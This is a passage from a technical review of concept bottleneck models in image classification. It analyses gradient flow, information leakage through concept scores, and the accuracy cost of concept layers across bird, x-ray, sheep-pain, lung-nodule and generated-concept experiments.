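On this estimate, the bird model loses far less than any of the language models, while the six-concept face model is in the same range as them. The theorem on training steps is consistent with this. For birds, 2*k* is 224, more than the 199 directions in the error, so the theorem does not guarantee any mismatch. For faces, 2*k* is only 12, well below the 255 directions in the error.

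Concept models also receive a training signal that language models lack, the concept loss. It acts directly on the layer, so the encoder can learn to recognise a black bill even if the species label provides no useful gradient. Koh and colleagues started with an encoder pretrained on other images, so it did not have to learn every feature from the compressed signal.

A narrow layer can affect learning even when it doesn't limit what the network can represent. If the encoder's last step and the label predictor are both linear, inserting a concept layer between features and species replaces one weight matrix with a product of two. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are Wider Nets Better Given the Same Number of Parameters?*, split weight matrices this way throughout ResNet-18, a common image network, at first without narrowing anything. The split network could represent the same functions,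 but its accuracy on two standard image datasets was clearly lower. They attribute the drop to gradient descent taking a different path.

On the bird dataset CUB, though, the narrow layer by itself seems to have reduced accuracy very little. Koh and colleagues' control network, which had a 112-unit layer but no concept loss, was about as accurate as a network without the layer. It had the same limit on rank, so compression is unlikely to explain much of the accuracy gap.

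### Narrow layers that train well

In some networks, a narrow layer speeds up learning. *Implicit Acceleration and Feature Learning in Infinitely Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2021) studies networks whose layers are all infinitely wide except one. In the standard theory of infinite networks, each hidden unit's response barely changes during training, so the network cannot learn new features. A layer of finite width restores that ability. The paper shows that, in the linear case, the infinite network with this layer trains like a finite two-layer network. Earlier work had found that having two layers can speed up gradient descent in a way that resembles momentum.

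In their simulations, the training loss fell faster with a narrow layer, both on handwritten digits and on photographs of dogs and deer. They also trained finite networks with layers 100,000 units wide on the digits, trying 36 widths from 1 to 9,000 for the narrow layer. Relatively narrow layers did best, but performance fell when the layer became extremely narrow. The width with the lowest test loss did not have the highest accuracy.

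These results show that narrow layers don't always slow training, but they don't contradict the rank argument. There are only ten digits, so a layer of ten units can pass back every direction of the error, and telling dogs from deer takes even fewer units. The speed-up is also relative to networks that can't learn features, and the networks behind concept models already learn them.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, provides another example. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, placed a fixed projection *B* after an agent's encoder. It reduces *D* features to *k* numbers along directions that have unit length and are at right angles, so that *B*ᵀ*B* is the identity matrix. They prove that nothing is lost in expressive power if the best value function is linear in the features and *k* is at least its rank. (A value function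 estimates the reward to expect from each situation.)

Their result on learning follows from one line of algebra. If *U* is the encoder's last weight matrix, the *k* numbers depend on it through *A* = *B*ᵀ*U*. The gradient for *U* is *B* times the gradient for *A*, so a training step changes *A* by *B*ᵀ*B* times the gradient for *A*, which is just the gradient for *A* because *B*ᵀ*B* is the identity. The projection therefore gives the same learning dynamics as training a *k*-unit layer directly. The proof does not cover the comparison with a wide network that has no such layer.

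In the experiments, two units were enough to match the unrestricted agent on simple control tasks, and one to three were enough on small arcade-style games. On larger Atari games and simulated robots, performance also recovered at a width that was small relative to the encoder's 512 or 256 features. The form of the layer also mattered. With eight units on a simulated humanoid, a fixed projection with ordinary random weights made the features grow rapidly and reduced performance. On the game Phoenix, a trainable projection failed completely at a larger width, where the fixed one worked.

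These agents have few outputs, so the layer again has little error to compress. Todorov and Sabatelli also report that their low-dimensional axes have no clear meaning. Their results support narrow layers in general, but not layers whose units must each match a named concept.

### Sigmoids and thresholds

A sigmoid reduces the label loss's gradient for each concept separately. If *z* is a concept's logit and *p* = σ(*z*) is the score passed to the label predictor, the sigmoid multiplies the gradient by its slope, *p*(1 − *p*), before it reaches the logit. But if the concept loss is cross-entropy, this factor cancels out of that loss's gradient with respect to the logit, leaving *p* − *c*, where *c* is the concept's true value.

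| Score *p* | Factor on the label's gradient | Size of the concept gradient if the concept is present | Size of the concept gradient if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | about 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If the model gives "black bill" a score of 0.99 on a bird with a yellow bill, the species label provides almost no gradient to correct it, while the concept label provides a gradient at nearly full strength (before multiplication by λ). Saturation is therefore a smaller problem for learning the concepts than for using the species label to refine them.

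Connecting the label predictor to the logits removes the sigmoid's derivative from the task gradient. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) mentions improved gradient flow as a reason to do this, but cites general work on activation functions rather than a test on concepts. The change also makes leakage easier. Once a correct logit reaches 5, raising it to 9 reduces the concept loss by less than 0.007, so training on the task loss can move the logit within that range with almost no effect on the concept loss. A predictor that uses logits can exploit the difference between 5 and 9, which a sigmoid would shrink to the difference between 0.9933 and 0.9999.

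The only direct evidence is the comparison described earlier, in which sigmoids raised the error of Koh and colleagues' joint bird model from 19.9% to 22.4%. This doubled the gap in error between the model and an ordinary network, but Koh and colleagues did not test whether harder optimisation was the cause. They had trained the sigmoid version to see whether it would benefit more from people's corrections, and it did.

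Both models used the same λ, but the balance between the concept and label losses still differed. The sigmoid's derivative, *p*(1 − *p*), is never above 0.25, so for given predictor weights the sigmoid cuts the label gradient at least fourfold and leaves the concept gradient unchanged. Unless the predictor's weights grow to compensate, the sigmoid model is in effect trained with a larger weight on the concepts. That would also fit its better response to corrections. Its higher error could therefore come from weak gradients, this shift in balance, or less leakage.

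An experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* shows that a sigmoid can reduce accuracy even when the encoder gets no gradient from the label. The data had two input features, three mutually exclusive concepts and a yes-or-no label, and training was sequential. The results were:

| Input to the label predictor | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original features | 99.3% |
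| Predicted concepts, linear outputs | 95.9% |
| Predicted concepts, sigmoid outputs | 89.5% |
| True concept labels | 74.5% |

The sigmoid lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points even though no task gradient passed through it to the encoder. It is reversible in principle, so it destroys no information, but it squeezes large differences into tiny ones, which gives the label predictor a harder function to learn. Both versions were much more accurate than a predictor given the true concept labels, so much of what the sigmoid suppressed was probably leaked information about the features. Some of the accuracy regained by using logits may therefore come from leakage rather than better learning of the concepts.

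A hard threshold blocks the label gradient completely, because its output stays at 0 or 1 except at the point where it jumps, so its derivative is zero everywhere else. In joint training with a plain threshold, the encoder therefore learns only from the concept loss, as it does in sequential training. One workaround is hard Gumbel-Softmax sampling, which outputs zeros and ones in the forward pass but uses the slope of a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

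### When the two losses disagree

Joint training adds the gradients of the task loss and the concept loss, and these gradients may point in different directions. If *a* is the task gradient over all the encoder's weights and *b* is the concept gradient over the same weights, multiplied by λ, then a small training step changes the task loss in proportion to −(|*a*|² + *a*·*b*). The concept loss slows progress on the task when *a*·*b* is negative, and the step increases the task loss when *a*·*b* is below −|*a*|².

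Suppose two sparrow species both have the label "striped crown", and the label predictor associates high scores for that concept with the first species. For a photograph of the second, the task loss pushes the score down while the concept loss pushes it up. If the scores are logits, the two gradients balance when λ(1 − *p*) equals the size of the task gradient, where *p* is the predicted probability of the concept. If λ is 0.01 and the task gradient is 0.002, *p* settles at 0.8 instead of approaching 1, so the model predicts a correct concept less confidently in order to separate the two species.

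Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues looked for signs of such competition by estimating how much information about the input the concept scores contained during training. The estimate fell in models with sigmoids or thresholds, which they attribute to balancing competing objectives. But it also fell in networks trained without concepts, which have only one objective, so competition can't be the whole explanation.

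Changing only the concept loss can substantially change the gradient. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces cross-entropy with a loss that compares the annotated concepts with concepts sampled from the model. This loss only trains the model to prefer the annotations to its own samples, and it produces no gradient when the two agree. If the model gives the annotated value a probability of *q*, the average size of the gradient is (1 − *q*)² instead of (1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.9, the average is 0.01 instead of 0.1.

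With the same number of units, the new loss raised accuracy on CUB from 75.3% to 80.0%. The concept scores also separated present from absent concepts slightly better. So part of the accuracy gap on CUB came from how the model learned its concepts rather than how many it had.

It is less clear why the new loss helped. Penaloza and colleagues designed it to resist wrong concept labels, which can arise on CUB when a crop removes the relevant part of the bird. They prove that label noise distorts its gradient less than cross-entropy's. But the reduction is smallest where a confident model disagrees with a label. At *q* = 0.1, the gradient is 0.9 under cross-entropy and still 0.81 under the new loss.

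Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that the sigmoid passes more of the label's gradient because the new loss puts less pressure on scores that are already correct to become extreme. In one example photograph, the cross-entropy model scored "white underparts" at 1.00 and the new model scored it at 0.71. The sigmoid's slope is almost zero at the first score and 0.21 at the second. However, a weaker concept loss would also produce the pattern seen on CelebA, where task accuracy rose from 28.3% to 31.0% while the concept scores became slightly less accurate.

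Koh et al., Espinosa Zarlenga et al. and Penaloza et al. do not report the size of the label gradient at the encoder or the angle between it and the concept gradient. Both are easy to record during joint training by backpropagating each loss separately. A label gradient that shrank as the scores became confident would suggest saturation, and a persistently negative *a*·*b* would suggest conflict between the losses.

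## Comparisons of the same network with and without a concept layer

Missing information and weak gradients are hard to observe inside a trained network, but the resulting loss of accuracy is easy to measure. The simplest test is to train the same network twice on the same data, once with a concept layer and once without. If the backbone (the pretrained part that turns an image into features) and the training budget stay the same, the drop in accuracy is due to the layer.

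Adding a concept layer narrows the network and ties each unit to a named concept. A control with a layer of the same width but no concept loss can separate the two effects. The drop in performance from the ordinary network to the control measures the effect of width, and the drop from the control to the concept model measures the effect of matching units to concepts. This second drop can still include the effects of missing information, wrongly predicted concepts and weak gradients.

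Even in a well-matched comparison, the concept model has an advantage because it is trained on the concept labels as well as the final label. This extra supervision can hide some of the performance lost by adding the concept layer.

### Birds and knee x-rays

Koh and colleagues trained all of these networks on both tasks. The bird figures are the share of photographs given the wrong species, and the x-ray figures are the typical error (root mean square) on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

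| Network | Bird error | X-ray error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no narrow layer | 17.3% | 0.443 |
| Layer of equal width, no concept loss | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Concept layer, joint training | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Concept layer, sequential training | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Concept layer, independent training | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Ordinary, with concepts as a side task | 16.2% | 0.425 |

Adding a bottleneck of 112 unlabelled units to the bird network raised its error by 0.2 percentage points, well within the variation between training runs. Adding the concept loss to a layer of the same width raised the error by a further 2.4 points under joint training and 6.8 points under sequential training. Nearly all of the gap on birds therefore comes from requiring the units to match concepts, rather than from the layer's width.

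Training on concept labels did not harm the encoder's features either. The most accurate bird network predicted the concepts as a side task but could use its entire last layer to predict the species. Learning to recognise bills and wings apparently helps to identify birds, and accuracy falls only when the label predictor receives nothing but the concepts.

The true concept labels on CUB identify every species, so the independently trained model's 24% error must come from predicted concept scores that differ from those labels. Joint training recovered 4.4 of the 6.8 points that sequential training lost, and it got slightly fewer concepts wrong (3.1% against 3.4%). Concept accuracy only measures whether each score falls on the right side of a threshold, so it could miss a shift in the jointly trained model's scores that helps predict the species.

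On the x-rays, the concept models did slightly better than both ordinary networks. Much of this gain probably comes from the additional labels. A network that predicted the concepts as a side task, without computing the grade from them, achieved about two thirds of the improvement. Its error was 0.425, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network and 0.418 for a concept model.

The x-ray task also suits concept models unusually well, since radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 signs, each absent from at least 95% of the training images, because including such rare signs had made the predicted grades less accurate.

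The study that collected the x-rays recorded most of the signs used as concepts only for people who had reached grade 2 on the original five-level scale in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues entered zero for everyone else. Those zeros depend on the grade, so the concepts may look more informative than they would if a radiologist had checked every x-ray for every sign.

### Small datasets and misleading backgrounds

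The sequential concept model trained on about a quarter of the x-ray data matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. This agrees with the linear theory described earlier.

Training with concepts required more labels, though, because ten concept labels and a grade on a quarter of the images add up to 2.75 times as many labels as one grade on every image. Koh and colleagues see the benefit when a new x-ray is expensive but a doctor who is already reading one can add a few notes with little extra work. On birds, the joint model had only a slight advantage over the ordinary network, and only when training data were scarce.

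Concept models did much better than the ordinary network when the background of a photograph was misleading. Koh and colleagues tested this by cutting each bird out of its picture and pasting it onto a new scene. During training, every species had its own kind of scene, so black-billed cuckoos might always appear on forest paths. For the test, they shuffled the scenes, so the cuckoos might appear in coffee shops instead. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential one.

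The ordinary network had learned to use the scene as a clue to the species. A concept model is less likely to do this because each of the 112 concepts occurs in at least ten species, so the encoder was trained on every concept against at least ten kinds of background. The protection was only partial, since the concept models still got about half the birds wrong. It also depends on the shift, because if all red-winged species had appeared by water, the "red wing" unit could have learned to detect water.

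### Pain in sheep

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán, 2026) found a different source of performance loss in a comparison that used 484 photographs of sheep, with pain graded as none, moderate or severe. The concept layer has eight scores from a clinical scale, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed". Annotators had marked these states separately on each ear, eye and nose.

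Most of the sheep were not in pain, so a model that always answered "no pain" would be right 69% of the time. The study therefore used Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement with the true grades and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected from the frequencies of the grades alone. The model that always predicts "no pain" scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Some networks also used a graph to mix the features of the ears, eyes and nose before making predictions.

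| Network | Kappa | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No concept layer, no graph | 0.609 | – |
| No concept layer, graph | 0.595 | – |
| No concept layer, graph and attention to clinical phrases | 0.578 | – |
| Concept layer, graph | 0.524 | 80.1% |
| Same layer without concept labels, graph | 0.528 | 10.9% |
| Concept layer, no graph | 0.446 | 91.1% |

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán put the loss from the concept layer at 0.05 to 0.09, comparing 0.524 with the layer to 0.578 and 0.609 without it. The second comparison changes the graph as well as the layer. When neither model uses the graph, the gap is 0.163. When both use it, without attention to phrases, the gap is 0.071. The graph seems to help the concept model by letting the score for an ear include information about the eyes and nose. Adding the graph raised agreement on pain, but the scores matched their own concepts less often.

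Removing the concept labels sharply reduced concept accuracy but left kappa almost unchanged. Matching the units to concepts therefore did not measurably reduce task performance here, although it did on birds.

The two controls differ, however, in how much they restrict the layer. The unlabelled units in the bird network could take any value. In the sheep network, each score still had to measure how closely a region resembled a fixed encoding of a clinical phrase, and the scores for each region had to add up to one. These restrictions are a more likely cause of the lost accuracy than the small number of scores. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán attribute the loss to passing a three-way decision through eight numbers, but eight numbers are plenty for three grades.

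The differences are also uncertain. Kappa had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.10 across the five test folds, and only 24 photographs showed severe pain. One concept, a nose drawn into a long V, is the scale's most severe nose state and appears only once in the dataset, which is too rare for the model to learn it. In a sample of test images, the model assigned it to six of eleven noses, all of them relaxed, and counted it as evidence against pain.

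### Lung nodules on three backbones

How much a concept layer reduces performance also depends on the network it is added to. In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) classified 764 lung nodules on CT scans as benign or malignant, using six concepts that radiologists had rated, including how spiky and how lobed a nodule is. They tested three backbones: a convolutional network, a vision transformer, and Mamba, which processes image patches in sequence. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant nodule above a random benign one.

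| Backbone | Without concept layer | With concept layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.9079 | 0.8454 | 0.0625 |
| Mamba | 0.8692 | 0.8428 | 0.0264 |
| Vision transformer | 0.8760 | 0.8725 | 0.0035 |

All the comparisons used the same patients, concepts and test folds, but the drop in performance from adding a concept layer ranged from almost nothing to six points. The convolutional network and the transformer predicted the radiologists' ratings about equally well, so errors in predicting the concepts do not explain why the convolutional network lost so much more. Perhaps it had learned signs of malignancy that the six concepts do not capture, and the transformer had not. On a dataset this small, a small drop may also mean that the network performed poorly even without the layer.

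Some evidence suggests that the six concepts leave out information. When Parveen and Zia replaced the predicted concepts with the radiologists' own ratings in a variant of the Mamba model, its AUROC rose from about 0.84 to 0.89, still below the 0.908 that the convolutional network achieved from the scans alone. The concept list omitted two other ratings in the database, calcification and internal structure. The comparison is rough, because the label predictor had learned from predicted concepts and may not have made the best use of the radiologists' ratings.

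Parveen and Zia did not train a network with six unlabelled units, so their results cannot separate the effect of limiting the layer to six units from the effect of tying those units to named concepts. They also used sequential training, so some of the drop in performance could come from training the concept predictor without gradients from the label loss.

### Learning from an opaque teacher

If poor training causes part of the gap, better training should close that part without new concepts or extra units. Tapli and colleagues tried this with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. They first trained an ordinary linear classifier, the teacher, on the features of a frozen backbone. They then trained a concept encoder to reproduce the scores a vision-language model gives when comparing an image with the text of each concept. Finally, they fitted a linear label predictor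 to these concept scores, using both the true labels and the teacher's outputs.

The teacher's outputs contain more detail than the labels. A photograph of a husky is labelled only "husky", while the teacher might also give a high score to "malamute" and a very low one to "teapot". The training loss compares the two models' outputs after dividing both by a number called the temperature, which makes the smaller scores count for more. Tapli and colleagues used a temperature of 2 on the two datasets below, which contain 100 object classes from ImageNet and 365 scene types from Places365.

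| Dataset | Concept model | With distillation | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% | 35% |
| Places365 | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% | 13% |

Distillation guides only the training of the label predictor, after the encoder has learned its concepts, so it cannot have added information to the concept scores. At least 3.2 of the 9 missing points on ImageNet100 were therefore due to how the label predictor learned to use those scores. It is less clear whether the predictor uses them as concepts, and Tapli and colleagues warn that nobody has yet checked the distilled models for leakage.

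On ImageNet100, the concept layer has 4,751 concepts, more than twice the number of backbone features, so a lack of width cannot explain the remaining gap. Part of the gap comes from making predictions depend on what the concepts mean. When Tapli and colleagues removed the non-linear step from the concept encoder, accuracy without distillation rose from 82.27% to 87.96%. But the encoder and label predictor then amounted to a single linear classifier, which could work without using the concepts' meaning. Such linear models exceeded 85% accuracy even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters, while the non-linear model lost about 25 points when its concepts were meaningless.

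Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, use a teacher differently, to choose the concepts. They start from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a backbone's features using a large pool of patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. In each round they find the images on which the concept model differs most from the teacher. They look for parts of those images that the teacher uses but the current concepts don't cover, then add the pattern that best accounts for the difference. They name the patterns only at the end.

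Over six image datasets, this left an average gap of 0.4 points with about 145 concepts, while selecting patterns at random left a gap of 2.1 points with 231 concepts. Classifying seven types of skin lesion was harder. The model came within two points of its teacher's accuracy, but it needed 135 concepts to reach even 90% of its own full accuracy.

These results agree with the equal-width control on birds. A fairly small layer reduces performance only slightly when its units do not have to match names fixed in advance. However, a person must work out afterwards what each unit means, and the name may fit badly. Stammer and colleagues also point out that their method selects whatever brings the model closer to the teacher, so it reproduces any shortcut the teacher has learned.

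### Why the gap differs between datasets

The completeness of the concept list has the clearest effect. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares two concept lists for FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes, on the same frozen backbone. The shorter list has eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes", which sort the ten classes into six groups. T-shirts and pullovers fall into the same group, for example, so a predictor given the true concepts gets at most 60% right. Adding three concepts for the season in which people wear an item raises that limit to 100%.

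| Model | 8 concepts | 11 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts only | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| Two models with hard concepts | 52.3% and 57.7% | 90.7% and 90.8% |
| Model with soft concepts | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Ordinary network | 92.7% | 92.7% |

With hard concepts, the gap to the ordinary network shrank from at least 35 points with the shorter list to about two with the longer one. The soft model had almost no gap with either list. With the shorter list, it beat the limit by 31 points, which is possible only through leakage. When Kalampalikis and colleagues restricted each class to the concepts logically relevant to it, a soft model's accuracy fell to 57.1%. A small gap is therefore poor evidence that a list is complete unless the study also reports how well the true concepts predict the label.

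With more classes, the concepts have more distinctions to cover. In Tapli and colleagues' experiments, the gap after distillation was 5.8 points with 100 classes and 11.9 with 365. On CelebA, where the task is to detect smiling, the ordinary network scored 78.5% and a soft model with seven facial concepts scored 79.3%. The number of classes is not the only factor, though, since one backbone lost six points on the lung task, which has only two classes.

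The source of the concept labels also matters. Tapli and colleagues kept the backbone and the list of concepts for ImageNet100 fixed and changed only the vision-language model that scored the images. The gap to the ordinary classifier was 1.2 points with SigLIP and 5.7 points with SAIL.

How closely a model keeps to its concept labels also affects the gap. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained several concept models on CUB with one frozen backbone:

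| Model | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 74.9% | – |
| Soft concepts | 73.8% | 80.9% |
| Soft concepts, expert links between concepts | 71.1% | 85.7% |
| Hard concepts, modelled as correlated | 70.6% | 90.3% |
| Hard concepts, predicted one after another | 67.0% | 94.2% |

The models that predict concepts more accurately predict species less accurately. These models differ in several ways, so the table does not prove that faithful concepts cause the loss. But a study that reported only the soft model would conclude that a concept layer lowers species accuracy by 1.2 points, and one that reported only the last model would conclude that it lowers it by 7.9.

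Freezing the backbone may make the concepts harder to learn. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, also used a frozen backbone on CUB and got 15 or more concepts wrong in about half of the photographs. They blame the species-level labels, but Koh and colleagues' encoders learned from the same labels and got only about four concepts wrong per photograph. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the bird photographs, which suggests that the frozen features caused many of the additional mistakes.

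## Experiments that vary the number of concepts

If a concept bottleneck model loses accuracy because its concepts leave out information, adding concepts should recover some of it. Researchers can test this by training the same kind of model on longer and shorter concept lists. But each new concept also adds a unit to the layer, and more information can leak through a larger layer, so accuracy may rise because of the extra unit rather than the extra concept.

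### Shortening the list on CUB

When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on CUB with only a fraction of the 112 concepts, task accuracy fell. Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the experiment in 2026 with several training schemes, and accuracy fell most for independently trained models.

His other experiments used 22 concepts, from a random quarter of CUB's 28 concept groups. An independently trained model with these concepts identified only 47.6% of the birds correctly. Koh and colleagues' independent model reached 76.0% with all 112 concepts, but it used a different backbone, so having fewer concepts may not explain the whole difference.

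Such a low figure may arise because a short list of concepts no longer gives each species its own combination, so the label predictor has to guess between species that share one. The number of possible combinations is not the limit, since twenty-two yes-or-no concepts have about four million, far more than 200 species need.

When two species have identical concept labels, joint and sequential models can often still distinguish them, because their soft scores may differ slightly between the two. An independent label predictor is trained on the identical binary labels, so it never learns to use these differences. Its accuracy is therefore the best measure of how much the named concepts contribute.

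### Linear predictors and Boolean rules

Adding concepts can make some kinds of label predictor less accurate. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) retrained several models on random subsets of the concepts for CUB and for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. As the number of concepts grew, linear predictors became more accurate, but two models that use Boolean rules, such as "black bill and white belly and not striped wings", became less accurate.

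The table shows their results for short and long lists. AwA2 is a newer version of the dataset of 50 kinds of animal that Lampert and colleagues used. CMR learns fixed rules for each class, while DCR generates a new rule for every image.

| Dataset | Concepts | Opaque network | Linear predictor | CMR, one rule per class | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 9 | 97.6% | 74.2% | 74.1% | 96.6% |
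| AwA2 | 85 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 95.3% | 26.0% |
| CUB | 22 | 81.3% | 54.6% | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| CUB | 112 | 81.7% | 68.6% | 0.5% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 143 | 87.6% | 81.5% | 10.3% | 17.2% |

On the animals, increasing the number of concepts from nine to 85 closed the linear model's gap. On the birds, the longer list of 112 concepts cut the gap from 27 points to 13. Since the 112 labels identify every species, the remaining 13 points must come from predicting the concepts or from using the predictions. The predictor's linear form explains little of this remaining gap, because replacing it with a small neural network gained less than two points with either list.

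De Santis and colleagues blame the collapse of the Boolean models on rules that require every condition to hold, since one wrong concept makes such a rule fail. If the encoder gets 3.4% of concepts wrong, as Koh and colleagues' independent model did, and the errors are independent, all the concepts in a 22-condition rule will be correct for 0.966²² = 47% of photographs. For a 112-condition rule, the figure is 2%. Real errors cluster in certain photographs, because one hidden wing can cause several errors at once, so real rules would work somewhat more often.

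A linear predictor tolerates errors because it adds up evidence. For example, it can count how many predicted concepts match each species' list. If two species differ on 20 concepts, the correct one scores higher unless the encoder gets at least ten of those 20 wrong. The more concepts the species differ on, the more errors the predictor can tolerate.

However, the number of concepts alone does not determine accuracy. On the animal images, with 85 concepts, CMR still got 95.3% right while DCR fell to 26.0%. Long rules can work if the encoder rarely makes mistakes. If it got each concept wrong 0.1% of the time, it would get all 85 conditions of a rule right on 92% of photographs.

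De Santis and colleagues also gave the model two linear formulas and a small network that uses the image to choose between them. With nine animal concepts, this raised accuracy from 74.2% to 97.3%. Because the choice depends on the image and not on the named concepts, the network is a side channel, and we can infer little about the nine concepts from the gain.

### Concepts from language models

Annotating thousands of photographs by hand limits how long a concept list can be. Newer methods avoid this by generating the concepts and their labels automatically. In the main ones, which *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) describes, a language model lists visual features for each class, and the method merges these lists. It then replaces human labels with scores from an image–text model such as CLIP, which gives matching pictures and captions similar vectors. Each score measures how well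 a photograph fits a feature.

Label-free CBM (Oikarinen et al., 2023) trains a layer on top of any backbone to reproduce CLIP's scores, and then a label predictor whose weights are mostly zero. LaBo, also from 2023, shortens the list of candidate phrases by optimisation, then uses CLIP's scores directly as the concept values.

Concept lists can run to thousands of entries, but a longer list doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between the concept model and an opaque network. On CIFAR-10, De Santis and colleagues' linear model trailed the opaque network by 6.1 points with 143 generated concepts. Tapli and colleagues used a much longer list for ImageNet100 and found a larger gap, though that task has ten times as many classes.

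Some generated concepts aren't visible. Srivastava and colleagues found "loud music" and "location" among the concepts in Label-free CBM. For one bird photograph, LaBo's main evidence included the phrase "often forming flocks with other goldfinches". A phrase like this nearly names the class, so it explains very little about the model's prediction.

VLG-CBM checks each phrase against the pictures with Grounding DINO, a network that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes. It discards boxes with a confidence below 0.15 and drops any phrase that has no box left in any training picture. The remaining boxes supply yes-or-no labels for training the concept layer. The layer is also trained on crops of single boxes, so that it learns to recognise a bird's bill from a picture of the bill.

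Measured against CUB's concept labels, the detector found 97% of the concepts present, but only 72% of its detections were correct. CUB's labels are unreliable for individual photographs, so some of these apparent errors may not be errors.

A more serious problem is that the concept labels depend on the class. For a photograph of a cuckoo, the detector searches only for phrases that the language model listed for cuckoos. Every other phrase gets the label "absent", even if the photograph shows the feature. If the language model listed "long slender tail" for cuckoos but not for magpies, the unit with that name learns to respond to cuckoos' tails and ignore magpies'. The concept layer learns something about the species even though training is sequential, so that no gradient from the species label reaches it.

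### Why random concepts work

Yan and colleagues found in 2023 that, as the list of concepts grew, randomly chosen concepts came close to the accuracy of carefully selected ones. If almost any long list gives similar accuracy, high accuracy is poor evidence that the model relies on the meaning of its concepts.

Srivastava and colleagues explain this with a theorem about an untrained concept layer. A backbone turns each photograph into *d* features, *z*, and an ordinary linear classifier computes the score for one class as *f*(*z*) = *w*ᵀ*z* + *b*. The concept layer instead computes *k* concept scores, *Wz*, where *W* is a matrix with one row per "concept" and entries drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. The label predictor then uses whatever weights *v* and constant *a* bring *v*ᵀ*Wz* + *a* closest to *f*(*z*).

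The predictor computes the same total as a linear classifier on the original features with the weight vector *W*ᵀ*v*. For any *v*, this vector is a combination of the *k* random rows, so it lies in the *k*-dimensional subspace they span. The predictor can exactly reproduce the part of *w* inside this subspace, but none of the rest.

The subspace points in a random direction, so no direction in the *d*-dimensional space has an advantage. On average, each of *d* perpendicular directions holds 1/*d* of the squared length of *w*. The part outside the subspace covers *d* − *k* of these directions, so its expected squared length is (1 − *k*/*d*)|*w*|². The effect of this missing part on the total depends on how much the features vary. If λ is their largest variance along any direction, the expected squared error is

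*E*(*k*) ≤ λ(1 − *k*/*d*)|*w*|² when *k* < *d*, and *E*(*k*) = 0 when *k* ≥ *d*

With 512 features, the bound falls by half at 256 random units and reaches zero at 512. From that width on, the label predictor can undo the random mixing and recover the ordinary classifier exactly. (The constant *a* absorbs any difference in the average.)

The theorem bounds the error in the totals, not the error rate. A small error in the totals changes the predicted class only when two classes are nearly tied, so accuracy can become high well before *k* reaches *d*. Srivastava and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, since an untrained layer came close to the best accuracy once enough units were available to each class.

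The proof requires that the step from features to scores be linear and that the label predictor receive the soft scores unrounded. If a threshold turns each score into 0 or 1, the predictor can no longer undo the mixing. This fits Tapli and colleagues' finding that meaningless concepts did little harm to linear models but a great deal of harm to a model with a non-linear step.

The theorem also implies that, for soft linear models, a rise in accuracy with the number of concepts does not prove that the added concepts supply information the shorter list lacked. Even an untrained layer, which has no concepts, becomes more accurate as it widens. A rise is stronger evidence in independently trained models, because their label predictors learn from true concept values and so cannot learn to reverse the mixing.

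Random units may even have an advantage over named ones. Their vectors spread evenly over the feature space, while the vectors for phrases such as "black wings" and "dark wings" point in nearly the same direction. A list with many near-duplicates would span fewer useful directions than the same number of random vectors.

### Counting only the concepts a class uses

To make comparisons fairer, Srivastava and colleagues propose counting the number of effective concepts, or NEC. It is the average number of concepts that have a non-zero weight for a class:

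NEC = (number of non-zero weights in the label predictor) / (number of classes)

A linear predictor that uses all 112 bird concepts for every species has a number of effective concepts (NEC) of 112. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights during training lowers the NEC. Part of the penalty is proportional to each weight's absolute value, which drives weak weights to exactly zero. The penalty starts strong enough to leave very few nonzero weights and is relaxed until the NEC is close to the target. The smallest remaining weights are then removed to reach the target exactly.

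They chose an NEC of 5 so that a user could check every concept behind a decision, although user studies are needed to find out how many concepts people can follow. The table gives task accuracy at this setting with a CLIP backbone. LM4CV, Yan and colleagues' method, searches for a short list of concepts and connects all of them to every class.

| Concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
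|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, untrained | 67.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% |
| LM4CV | 53.7% | 14.6% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
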